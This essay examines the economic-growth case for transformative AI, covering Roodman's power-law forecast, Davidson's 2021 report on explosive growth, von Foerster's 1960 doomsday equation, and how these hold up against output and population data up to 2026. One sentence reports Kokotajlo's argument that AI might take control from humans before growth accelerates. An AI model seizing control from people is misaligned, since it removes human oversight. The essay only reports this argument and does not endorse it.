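# Long-run economic growth as a case for transformative AI this century: the record from 2020 to 2026

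## The growth argument as it stood in 2021

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (David Roodman, 2020) put it at about $74 trillion for 2019, in 1990 dollars, twice its level in 2000. Since 1900 it has grown by about 3% a year on average. In 2020 and 2021, Roodman and a few colleagues at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, argued that artificial intelligence (AI) might raise that rate about tenfold before 2100. Their argument starts with the growth of farming populations ten thousand years ago and brings in AI only at the last step.

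Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), the longest treatment of the question, used "explosive growth" to mean GWP growth of more than 30% a year. An economy growing by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing by 30% doubles in a little over two and a half. Davidson illustrated this pace with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

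### Who made the argument, and why

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, as part of an effort to advise donors beyond Tuna and Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that by then it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion, and that it had funded work on AI safety since 2015. The writings of 2020 and 2021 first appeared under the old name.

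Open Philanthropy funded malaria treatment, farm animal welfare and AI safety, and how much it should give to AI safety depended on how large AI's effects might be and how soon they might come. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky addressed both questions in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and put the chance of its arrival within 20 years at 10% or more. Many readers took the term to mean something much milder, like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences, so Muehlhauser explained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that the comparison was literal.

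Ajeya Cotra, another researcher there, then defined transformative AI in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as AI that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. That is about 32% a year, though Davidson gives her threshold as roughly 20 to 30%. She said that a plausible case for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years would justify moving money from other causes to AI risk. It would also justify more specific bets, since a funder could guess which institutions and kinds of system would matter. If there were no plausible case for it in the next 30 years, slower projects such as work with high school students would look better.

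Roodman published his study of long-run growth on 15 June 2020. In September, Open Philanthropy announced a report by Joseph Carlsmith on how much computing power would match the human brain, and Cotra (2020) shared *Draft report on AI timelines*, which drew on Carlsmith's report and gave a probability of about 80% for transformative AI by 2100. Davidson thought 80% was high for such an extraordinary claim. Cotra's forecast would have to be wrong if economists had strong reasons to expect 3% growth until 2100, so he examined whether they did in a report published in June 2021. Starting that summer, Karnofsky retold the whole case for general readers in Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, adding his own argument that growth at the present rate cannot last.

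### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Roodman's data series starts in 10,000 BCE with an estimated 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, for a world product of $1.6 billion. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses this series to show that growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took more than six thousand years and the next about five hundred. Simply extrapolating the pattern would put growth at 30% a year within a few decades.

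Growth of this kind is super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself rises. In exponential growth, the rate and the doubling time are fixed, so an economy that doubles every 24 years is four times its original size after 48 years. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes 24 years, the next 12, the next 6 and the next 3. The economy is then 16 times its original size after 45 years, and if doubling times kept halving, its size would reach infinity after 48 years.

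Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a "power law", in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, to a series of world output. The best-fitting curve reaches infinite output at a finite date, for which the median estimate is 2047. Roodman did not believe output would become infinite, but he took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and might shoot up or collapse.

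How far back the acceleration goes is uncertain. Ancient output figures are mostly guesses about population multiplied by a guess about subsistence income, and Davidson conceded that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. In that case, the history would look more like one large step around the industrial revolution than a gradual acceleration. Most economists who write on the very long run describe it as a step. A step gives less reason to expect another rise soon, though it does not rule one out.

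### Steady growth in the richest countries

A shorter but much better record is evidence against this. Economists separate world growth into population growth, catch-up by poorer countries, and growth in output per person at the "frontier", the countries with the most advanced technology. Frontier output per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. In the United States, by Roodman's figures, growth has averaged 1.7% a year since 1820. Catch-up growth ends when a country has caught up, as it did in Japan, and the United Nations expects population growth to slow. The natural forecast from these trends is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century.

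The standard theory of growth gives the same forecast, but partly by assumption. In Robert Solow's model, output depends on labour, capital (machines, buildings) and technology, and part of each year's output is invested in new capital. This investment alone cannot sustain growth, because capital has diminishing returns. Davidson gives the example of laptops. A billion excellent laptops, given to the workers who would gain most, would raise world output noticeably, and a second billion would help somewhat. After ten billion, another billion would do almost nothing, because there would be too few people to use them. Long-run growth therefore has to come from technology, which Solow assumed improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman objects that such a model produces steady growth only because the modeller assumed it. Once technology and labour also respond to output,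 steady growth almost never results.

### The feedback loop and its break

Davidson's explanation for both records rests on two ideas from growth economics. The first is the accumulable input, one whose stock grows when output grows. Suppose a better plough raises the harvest of a village of 100 people from 100 tonnes of grain to 120. If the villagers raise more children until 120 people live on the 120 tonnes, labour is accumulable. If they remain 100 and enjoy 1.2 tonnes each, labour is not accumulable, because the village is richer but has no more people to work the fields or invent the next plough.

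The other idea is increasing returns, where doubling every input more than doubles output. This can happen because any number of factories can use the same design, while each needs its own lathe. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills) and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double the stock of each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology as well makes each copy twice as productive, so output rises from 1 to 4. The next generation has four times as much output to reinvest, so each stock gains 4 units instead of 1 and rises from 2 to 6. Tripling both technology and the other inputs multiplies output by nine, from 4 to 36. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have gone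 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

In a one-input version, let output be Y = K^α, where K stands for everything accumulable, and let a fixed share s of output go into new K. Then K grows at the rate s × K^(α−1). The dividing line is α = 1, where this rate is constant. Each time K quadruples, the rate halves if α is 0.5 and doubles if α is 1.5. Whether growth slows, holds steady or accelerates therefore depends on how much of what an economy uses is accumulable, and labour is a large part of what any economy uses.

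On this account, labour was accumulable before about 1880, and an ideas feedback loop drove growth. More ideas meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas. Davidson gives a rough illustration in which every 100 new ideas allow the population to double. A few million people might take 3,000 years to have the first 100 ideas. Twice as many people would have the next 100 in perhaps 1,000 years, and the 100 after that would take 300.

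The economist Michael Kremer supplied some evidence for the loop in 1993. He compared five regions that had developed in isolation and found that they ranked in the same order by population in 10,000 BCE as by level of technology in 1500. Such a match would occur by chance one time in 120, so the evidence is only suggestive. Davidson noted that part of the pattern may have another explanation, because Eurasia began with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, and that alone might account for Australia's late start in farming.

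From about 1880, during the demographic transition, people in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer without adding to the population, which broke the feedback loop. Growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising for other reasons, but it stopped accelerating. Davidson thought a "semi-endogenous" growth model captured this best. In that model, ideas get steadily harder to find, so steady growth requires an ever larger number of researchers. Consistent with this, the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years while income per person grew at a constant rate. Davidson also took seriously the model's implication that growth in living standards will slow if population growth slows this century and nothing replaces the missing researchers.

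Frontier growth levelled off at about 1900, which fits the timing of the fall in births. But this is a single break in a single history, and it could have other causes. Perhaps new ideas became much harder to find in the 20th century, and the fall in births was a coincidence. Davidson judged the fall in births the more likely cause, though with some doubt, because in the models he examined growth would have kept accelerating if population had still responded to output, even with ideas as hard to find as they are now.

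### AI as a new supply of labour

Davidson imagined Google announcing a robot that could do anything a human labourer can do, at lower cost. Total labour would then be people plus robots, and output could buy more robots. The village's 20 extra tonnes of grain would again turn into more workers, some of them in research. The old loop would return with machines in place of children, as more ideas brought more output, more output bought more AI systems, and more AI systems produced more ideas. The laptops would no longer run out of users either. Models built to explain the steady growth of the 20th century lead to the same conclusion if one assumption is changed to let capital replace labour easily enough. The usual measure of this is the elasticity of substitution. Many models require a value above 1, which means that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large one, can replace any given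 worker.

The argument then depends on how completely AI replaces human labor. Davidson had in mind AI that could do most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories. If a few essential tasks still need people, those tasks can hold back the whole economy, however fast the rest improves. Slow laboratory experiments or mining raw materials might do the same even if AI did every job. Davidson counted such bottlenecks among the strongest objections.

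He also made a more modest argument for readers who trust none of these models. Growth has risen greatly before, for reasons nobody fully understands, and it seems to have slowed for about a thousand years after 1 CE before picking up again. A steady stretch of 120 years is therefore too short to rule out another rise. Overall, he estimated a probability of at least 10% for explosive growth by 2100 and thought stagnation was also quite possible.

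### Claims open to checking

Most of the growth argument concerns future decades, but parts of it can be checked against annual figures, most plainly those for world output. The bare power-law curve implies that growth should already have been well above 3% a year at the start of the 2020s. The feedback-loop account implies that growth should have stayed near its old rate, since no AI at the time could do most people's work. Several years of ordinary growth would therefore be strong evidence against the curve, but they would barely test the feedback-loop account.

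Statistics on productivity, capital and wages are a more sensitive test, because signs of machines replacing workers on a large scale should appear there before world growth gets near 30%. The Yale economist William Nordhaus had looked for such signs and not found them. Davidson accepted this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within about 20 years. The argument also requires AI systems to do a long list of jobs, so their abilities are another test. Investment is a third, because the feedback loop continues only if people put output into chips, data centres and the training of new systems.

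*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that AI might take control from humans before economic growth accelerated, so steady growth would not prove that AI was weak. If he was right, AI capabilities deserve more attention than GWP.

By 2021, Roodman had named a median year, Cotra and Davidson had given probabilities by 2100, and Karnofsky had said there was at least a 10% chance by 2036. Each has since had several years of data on which to keep, revise or drop that forecast, and their choices are also part of the record.

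## Roodman's curve and world output since 2019

Roodman's power-law curve is the easiest of these forecasts to check, because it gives a growth rate for every year. The whole curve follows from one assumption about how the growth rate depends on the size of the economy.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

Under exponential growth, the growth rate is a constant, s. Roodman's curve replaces s with s × y^B, where y is world output. If B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy expands. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which means the growth rate doubles each time output multiplies by about 3.5.

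It is easier to see why output y becomes infinite on a definite date by following x = 1/y^B, which shrinks towards zero as output grows. When output grows at the rate s × y^B, x shrinks at B times that rate, so it falls each year by B × s × y^B × x. Since x is 1/y^B, the powers of y cancel, and x falls by B × s every year, whatever the size of the economy. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, and x can only be zero if y is infinite.

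If T is the number of years left until that date, then x equals s × B × T, and two formulas follow:

output = (s × B × T)^(−1/B)

growth rate = 1 / (B × T)

The second formula no longer contains s, so the growth rate depends only on B and the number of years left. With B at 0.55, growth is 6.5% a year when 28 years remain and about 18% when ten remain. Output doubles each time the remaining time shrinks by about a third. An economy with 28 years left doubles in about nine years, again in the next six, and again in the next four.

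Roodman's curve through the gross world product (GWP) data passes $500 trillion in 2037, ten times the output of 2007. It reaches $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later.

### Shocks and data

A smooth curve leaves out accidents of history such as plagues, wars, and inventions that come early or late. Roodman wanted a version that included them, partly because he hoped it would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. He used stochastic calculus, which describes quantities that receive a small random push at every moment and is also used to price stock options.

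In Roodman's equation, output changes for three reasons. Reinvestment adds s × y^B, the growth of the smooth curve. Depreciation removes a fixed percentage each year. A random push also changes output, and its typical size depends on a parameter, σ, and on the level of output. A push has lasting effects because later growth starts from the new level, so an economy that happens to invent the wheel a thousand years early will also tend to take off early.

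Roodman tied the size of the pushes to output by a formula he chose for convenience. With this formula, the substitution x = 1/y^B turns the equation into one already solved in finance. He could then calculate the exact probability of each figure in the historical series, given the figure before it, and look for the values of s, B, σ and the depreciation rate that made the whole series most probable. He acknowledged that a formula chosen for convenience may misjudge how random history has been.

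The series multiplies estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. The population figures up to 1400 come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Most of the income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who published world estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and for more frequent dates after that. Roodman assumed that income moved in step with population between the dates Maddison covered. This gets some episodes wrong. In his series, income per person falls between 1300 and 1400, but historians believe that it rose in Europe after the Black Death. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. He used growth rates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for the years after 2010, and the series ends in 2019.

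### Results and misfits

The estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and a statistical test firmly rejected plain exponential growth. The model's randomness did not soften the result as Roodman had hoped. Starting from 2019 output, the fitted model put the chance that output would never become infinite at about 1 in 10^69. The median year for output to become infinite was 2047, give or take 16 years. That margin assumes that the model is right and covers only the uncertainty in estimating the median from the data.

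Davidson used the same fitted model to estimate when growth would first exceed 30% in a single year, the threshold for explosive growth. The median was 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. The formula alone gives a similar date, since growth reaches 30% about six years before output becomes infinite.

Roodman also fitted the model to longer and denser versions of the data. He "mildly" preferred the first of the four versions below.

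| Data used | B | Median year of infinite output | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 years |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 years |
| From 1 million BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 years |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 years |

He dropped the oldest figures because the development of language probably changed how societies grow. His reason for using every tenth year after 1950 was that annual figures contain booms and slumps around a trend, which could pull the estimate of B down. That is a fair concern, but the choice moves the date by 26 years, more than the stated margin. The ancient figures, the most doubtful part of the series, matter less than one might think. When Roodman raised or lowered all his figures according to how uncertain each was,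 the date moved only between 2043 and 2050. (The dispute over whether early growth accelerated smoothly or in steps is a separate matter, which Karnofsky's series takes up.)

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to data from before a given year and then simulating many possible paths to that year. Actual output in 1820 was higher than on about 95% of the paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those years included some of the industrial revolution. All four figures since 1990 were low in the simulated range. The model therefore predicted too little growth for the century after 1820 and too much for recent decades.

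The pattern in these misses matters more than any one of them, because the high figures come in one run and the low figures in another. If only random shocks caused the misses, a high figure would be no more likely after a high figure than after a low one, but a test rejects that independence (p = 0.007). Davidson attributes the run of low figures to population no longer responding to output after the demographic transition.

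Roodman's fit is also in tension with data on research. He converted his B into a measure of how the return on research spending changes as technology advances. At zero, a given sum buys the same advance at any level of technology, and at negative values each advance makes the next one harder. His fit implies about 0.2, close to zero, but he obtained about −3 from data on United States research from 1930 to 2015. He argued that growth could still accelerate at −3, because in his example with four inputs growth remains unstable for any value above −9, provided that rising output increases all four. That condition has not held for population since about 1880.

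### What an infinite forecast could mean

Roodman defended his curve against the charge of mere curve-fitting by building a model economy with technology, capital, population and skills, in which output adds to all four. As such an economy accelerates, each input comes to follow nearly the same kind of one-variable curve that he fitted to world output, so the curve is a simplified relative of standard growth models. He simulated the economy from two almost identical starting points. With technology, capital and skills at 0.03117 units each, it stagnated for a long time and then exploded around 1800, but at 0.03107 it shrank into a poverty trap.

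Roodman thought the model's prediction of infinite output showed that it leaves things out. New ideas take time to spread, but in the model they spread instantly. Adding a time lag is enough to replace infinite output with very large output. People also change how much they save and invest when circumstances change, whereas the model keeps those shares fixed.

The last omission is natural resources. Roodman tested its effect by adding a stock of resources that sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up. The slow growth of this stock made the economy take off about a thousand years earlier than it did with fixed resources. The takeoff then used up resources faster than sunlight replaced them, and output fell to zero. This result shows that a model with accelerating growth can reproduce the past without predicting infinite output, and that the same acceleration can end in collapse.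 Roodman did not offer it as a forecast.

### Seven years of ordinary growth

Roodman did not publish a year-by-year path for the 2020s. The simplified path below applies the two formulas to his estimates of B and the infinite date, leaving out the random pushes and depreciation. In 2019, 28 years before the infinite date, growth is 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year. In 2026, with 21 years left, it is 1/(0.55 × 21), or 8.7%. Between those years, output grows by a factor of (28/21)^(1/0.55), or about 1.7.

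Roodman's series relies on IMF figures for its last years, so they are the natural comparison. They show world output falling by a little under 3% in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, and rebounding by about 6.5% in 2021. Growth was between 3.5% and 4% in 2022, about 3.5% in 2023, and a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025. Because 2026 is not over, the last row assumes growth of 3% for that year.

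| Year | Growth rate on the curve | Output on the curve (2019 = 100) | Actual output (2019 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6.5% | 100 | 100 |
| 2020 | 6.7% | 107 | 97 |
| 2021 | 7.0% | 114 | 104 |
| 2022 | 7.3% | 123 | 108 |
| 2023 | 7.6% | 132 | 111 |
| 2024 | 7.9% | 143 | 115 |
| 2025 | 8.3% | 155 | 119 |
| 2026 | 8.7% | 169 | 122 |

In Roodman's 1990 dollars, the curve implies a world economy of about $124 trillion in 2026, but the actual figure is about $90 trillion. Growth came near the curve's rate only in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. The pandemic does not explain the gap, because an economy growing at a steady 3.5% a year would have been only 27% larger in 2026 than in 2019. The gap is slightly wider in World Bank figures, which convert currencies at market exchange rates and so give less weight to fast-growing poorer countries. They show growth about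 half a percentage point lower in most years.

### How slowly the date moves

The wide gap between the curve and actual output changes the forecast surprisingly little. Restarting the curve from actual 2026 output, with the same s and B, moves the date of infinite output from 2047 to about 2051. The number of years left is proportional to 1/y^B. Output is 1.22 times its 2019 level, and 1.22^0.55 is about 1.12, so the 28 years left in 2019 have become about 25. If total growth since 2019 were 19% instead of 22%, the date would still be about 2051.

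Slow growth hardly delays the date because the curve bases its growth rate only on the size of the economy, not on how fast the economy has lately been growing. Restarted from 2026 output, the curve implies growth of 7.2% a year, although actual growth has been near 3% for years. If output grew by 3% a year until 2047, the forecast would have failed, but a curve restarted that year would imply growth of 10% a year and infinite output by about 2065.

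The same formula gives a very different date if it starts from the growth rate. At 3% growth, it leaves 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, until projected output becomes infinite, which puts the date in the late 2080s. Neither starting point is obviously right. Starting from output assumes that the historical link between the size of the economy and its growth rate still holds, though that link has overpredicted growth for at least 30 years. Starting from the growth rate assumes that acceleration will resume from today's slower pace.

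The random shocks in Roodman's model make it even harder to refute. With his fitted values and 2019 output, the random part of a year's growth has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, although yearly world growth in his own data stayed between −1% and 7.5% from 1951 to 2019. With shocks that large, output growth of only 22% in seven years is about one standard deviation below the middle of the model's range, and roughly one simulated history in seven would have growth that low or lower. Seven years of data therefore cannot reject the model on their own. The stronger evidence against it is that this shortfall extends a run of low figures that began around 1990, whereas independent shocks should have produced some high ones by now.

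Refitting the model is a harsher test than restarting it from a later level of output, because a refit also changes B. In one of Roodman's robustness checks, which stopped the series in 2000, B was 0.595 and the median date was 2031. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Restarting the 2000 curve from the 2019 level would have moved the date to about 2040, but the full refit lowered B to 0.55 and moved the date to 2047, 16 years later than the original estimate. A refit with data to 2026 would probably lower B again, so 2051 is likely to be too early even under the model's assumptions.

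### The population curve of 1960

An older curve of the same kind has already reached its end date. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, rather than output, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that crowding slows population growth in most animals because individuals compete, but people can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might protect itself better and grow faster. In their model, the growth rate therefore rises with population, as Roodman's rises with output.

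The fitted formula puts population at 179 billion divided by T^0.99, where T is the number of years left until late 2026. It matched two thousand years of estimates to within about 7%. The best estimate of the end date was 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, plus or minus 5.5 years. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quoted the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who said that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The 1960 paper argued that people would not starve, because technology had always kept pace with population, and joked that they would instead be "squeezed to death."

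The date has now passed. The formula gives a world population of about 96 billion at the start of 2025. The UN's estimate for that year is 8.2 billion, which the UN Food and Agriculture Organization cited in a report on soil, according to Sputnik's *联合国粮农组织：2015年以来全球人口增长8亿* (2026). The table compares the formula with the population figures in Roodman's series and the UN estimate for 2025.

| Year | Formula of 1960 | Actual population |
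|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 6.9 billion |
| 2019 | 23 billion | 7.6 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

The formula that predicted an infinite population underestimated the world's population for more than 30 years after its publication. In 1990 the actual total was still slightly above the formula's, but it was growing about 1.6% a year, while the formula implied 2.7%. Actual growth had peaked at 2.1% in 1968. The formula's total did not overtake the actual one until roughly a decade after 1990. Recent growth rates are also the better early test of Roodman's curve, and the curve has been failing that test for decades.

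World population did not reach a limit set by hunger or crowding. The 1960 paper had suggested that society might hold population steady through a "peoplo-stat", a control that would work like a thermostat. It estimated that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. The average number of children per woman did fall by about half, from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. The fall had no single cause, but many economists connect it to rising incomes and to parents choosing to have fewer children and educate them better. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argued that von Foerster never believed in the date and wanted to show that some such control would have to appear. On that reading, the paper was a warning about a trend that did later break.

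Roodman had already drawn part of this lesson in 2020, when he wrote that such a quick failure "should instill humility in anyone trying to predict the human trajectory". His own method, applied to population up to 2019, gives a median date of 2175 for infinite population, about a century and a half after von Foerster's. He thought his model suited population less well than output, because applying it to population makes population the only source of its own growth. He thought it suited income per person even less well, since the fit was worse and the median date was 2028. World income per person has continued to grow slowly, so that date will very probably pass as von Foerster's did.

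### The paper in 2026

Roodman's paper appeared on a public preprint server in May 2026. It is still dated 15 June 2020, but its opening differs from the version available that summer. The earlier abstract, which the blog (Roughly) Daily (2020) quoted on 27 June 2020, opens by asking whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions were one-off events and whether growth is exponential or faster. Since the blog quoted that abstract twelve days after the printed date, the new wording was probably written after 15 June 2020.

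The later abstract presents the paper as a comparison of two ways of forecasting, the inside view and the outside view, which Roodman took from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An inside view is based on the details of the case, and here it gives the standard forecast of growth of 2.5% a year or less. An outside view ignores those details and is based on how often similar things have happened before. Roodman's curve supplies the outside view, and he wrote in the later text that its role is to add insight, not to override the inside view.

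This framing makes a weaker claim for the curve. A reader of the first version might have taken 2047 as the output of the best available model of history, while the second version treats it as one consideration in an argument about how stable growth is. But the new abstract is less open about the curve's faults. In the earlier abstract, Roodman said that the model fits poorly with both the growth surge of the 19th century and the steady growth of recent decades. The new abstract omits this, though the body of the paper still reports both misfits in full. The new abstract also adds a claim that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

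Roodman's main results did not change in 2026. B is still 0.55, the median year is still 2047, and he still concludes that the world economy is unstable. The data are also unchanged. The series stops at 2019, and its last growth rates come from the IMF's April 2020 database. He therefore did not compare his forecast with what happened in the seven years after his data ended.

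## Davidson's 2021 report on AI and explosive growth

In 2021, a year after Roodman published his curve, Davidson decided against using it as a forecast. He concluded in his report that models that extrapolate accelerating growth give no reason to expect more of it this century, because they assume, openly or implicitly, that extra output leads to more people. The demographic transition ended that link in the richer countries.

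Davidson's forecast therefore depended on whether something could take the place of the missing people.

### The case against extrapolating

The curve fits the richest countries even worse than it fits the world. Davidson estimated that world output had departed from the accelerating trend for about 50 years, growing 5.4-fold in that time, and that output in the frontier countries had departed from it for about 120 years, growing 10- to 15-fold. When Roodman fitted his model to French income per person, every figure after 1870 fell below the model's median. There had been earlier pauses, but world output grew only 1.7-fold during the one from 200 BCE to 1000 CE. Davidson took the size of the recent departure as weak evidence of a systematic cause rather than chance.

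He also built a rival extrapolation that starts from the world's actual growth rate. He divided history into periods in which output grew 1.6-fold, recorded how the growth rate changed from each period to the next, and projected forward by drawing from those changes at random, with more weight on recent ones. In the past, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time output doubled. The median date for explosive growth was about 2090, almost half a century later than Roodman's, with a 10% chance by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens. Too little time has passed since 2021 to tell whether this version is better, because a single period takes about 16 years at 3% growth.

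Davidson trusted economists' standard forecast of steady or slowing growth unless AI came to replace workers easily, in which case he trusted a forecast between the two projections.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

The main competitor to the demographic explanation is that ideas became much harder to find in the 20th century. Growth economists express this with a parameter, φ, in an equation for technology, A:

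growth rate of A = research effort / A^(1−φ)

If φ is 1, a fixed research effort keeps technology growing at a fixed rate forever. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020, from 80 years of American data, that φ is about −2.1. (Roodman's figure of −3 is based on research spending instead of the number of researchers.) With φ rounded to −2, the equation divides research effort by A³, so each time technology doubles, it takes eight times the research effort to keep it growing at the same rate. In the long run, technology rises with the cube root of research effort.

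Estimates that cover the last 10,000 years give a φ of about 0.5, which corresponds to a factor of only 1.4. The worsening from 1.4 to 8 might therefore have ended the acceleration by itself.

Davidson tested this by putting the modern value of φ, which makes new ideas hard to find, into Kremer's model of the pre-industrial world, where population rises in step with output. If land accounts for a quarter of production and people for three quarters, doubling the population multiplies output by 2^0.75 through extra labour and, eventually, by 2^0.33 through extra ideas. The exponents add up to 1.08, so output more than doubles and can feed more than twice as many people. Growth therefore accelerates even when ideas are as hard to find as they are today. But if population does not respond to output, these models give steady growth for any φ below 1, however easy ideas are to find.

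The result is less secure than Davidson's word "comfortably" suggests. If land's share is a third, which was Kremer's own high-end estimate, the exponents add up to exactly 1 and growth does not accelerate. Davidson thought it about 75% likely that population growth was the ultimate cause of the last century's steady growth, which leaves room for that doubt.

This confidence came partly from how weak the alternatives were. Most other models that generate steady growth internally need a parameter to take one exact value, such as φ = 1. If the value is slightly higher, growth goes to infinity, and if it is slightly lower, growth falls to zero. Solow wrote that you would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect one such model to hit its exact value. A semi-endogenous model needs only a growing number of researchers, which the 20th century had.

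### Births, researchers and ideas since 2021

Births have fallen faster than forecasters expected. In 2019 the United Nations projected a world population of 10.9 billion in 2100, still rising slightly. In its 2024 revision, it projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a decline. Women now have about 2.25 children on average worldwide. China's population began to shrink in 2022, and South Korean women were having 0.72 children each in 2023. World income per person rose over the same period, so Davidson's premise that extra output no longer brings extra people still holds. The fall in births is only weak support for his explanation of why growth stopped accelerating, though, because someone who blamed scarce ideas would have expected the same fall.

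His explanation also implies that growth in the richest countries will slow. If technology rises with the cube root of research effort, it grows a third as fast as research effort. Income per person grows somewhat faster than technology, because capital builds up alongside it. For incomes to keep rising by 2% a year, research effort has to double about every 20 years. If the number of researchers grew no faster than world population, which is growing by about 0.85% a year, incomes would rise by only about 0.5% a year. Davidson cited a 2017 projection by the economist Peter Kruse-Andersen of 0.45% annual growth for the rest of the century.

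No such slowdown is visible yet. Income per person in the United States has kept growing by roughly 2% a year since the pandemic recovery. This is consistent with semi-endogenous models, because growth in the number of researchers has not yet slowed with population growth. China's research and development staff grew from about 5.7 million full-time equivalents in 2021 to 7.2 million in 2023. One estimate Davidson used attributes 58% of American growth since 1950 to the rising share of people in research and another 20% to better education. Neither the research share nor education levels can rise indefinitely, but nobody knows whether the limit is ten years away or fifty.

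Newer work has complicated the evidence that ideas are harder to find. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, found that new work increasingly builds on earlier work without displacing it. Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that much of this trend came from records with missing references. Fort, Goldschlag, Liang and colleagues challenged the evidence more directly in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They followed American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen and that the link between patents and growth had stayed fairly stable. Growth unrelated to patenting had declined.

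If patents are a good measure of new ideas, −2 is too low a value for φ, and AI researchers would increase growth more than Davidson assumed. That would also weaken his explanation of growth over the last century, because something other than a shortage of ideas would be holding growth back.

### Returns with and without human workers

The exponents from Kremer's model also show what AI would have to change. Let output today be A × K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is capital and L is human labour, and let research use capital and labour in the same proportions. Human labour does not grow with output, so only capital and technology accumulate. Doubling capital multiplies output by 2^0.4. It also multiplies research effort by 2^0.4, which eventually multiplies technology by the cube root of that, or 2^0.13. The exponents add up to 0.53, so twice the capital yields only 1.4 times the output, and growth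 from reinvestment alone slows towards zero.

If AI robots do every job, capital takes over labour's share of production. Davidson assigned a tenth of production to land and natural resources, which nobody can accumulate. Output is then A × K^0.9, where A is technology and K is the stock of machines, robots included. Research also depends on K^0.9. Doubling K multiplies output by 2^0.9 directly and by 2^0.3 through technology, which together make 2^1.2, or about 2.3. That is enough output to build more than twice as many new machines, so growth accelerates.

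The table applies the same calculation to cases in between, with φ at −2 throughout.

| Who does the work | Direct effect of capital | Effect through technology | Sum | Output when capital doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and machines, as today | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 1.4 times |
| AI does all research, people still make the goods | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.6 times |
| Capital's share is 75% in both | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.0 times |
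| AI makes all goods, people still do the research | 0.90 | 0.13 | 1.03 | slightly over 2 times |
| AI does both | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 2.3 times |

In Davidson's equivalent form of the condition, capital's share in research divided by one minus its share in production must exceed 3. The ratio is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, today and would be 0.9/0.1, or 9, with full automation. Capital's share had risen by about five percentage points in 20 years, so he thought it would not reach 75% within the next couple of decades but might by 2100.

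Perhaps surprisingly, automating research alone is not enough to cause explosive growth. Davidson had two answers to this. He was more convinced by the first, that working out how to automate a task is itself research, so AI that did all research would soon automate the production of goods as well. The second is that ideas may be less scarce in some fields than in others. He cited estimates of φ of about 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software. At 0.8, doubling the technology requires only 15% more research effort, so progress in AI itself could accelerate while research in general got harder. His later models rely heavily on this possibility.

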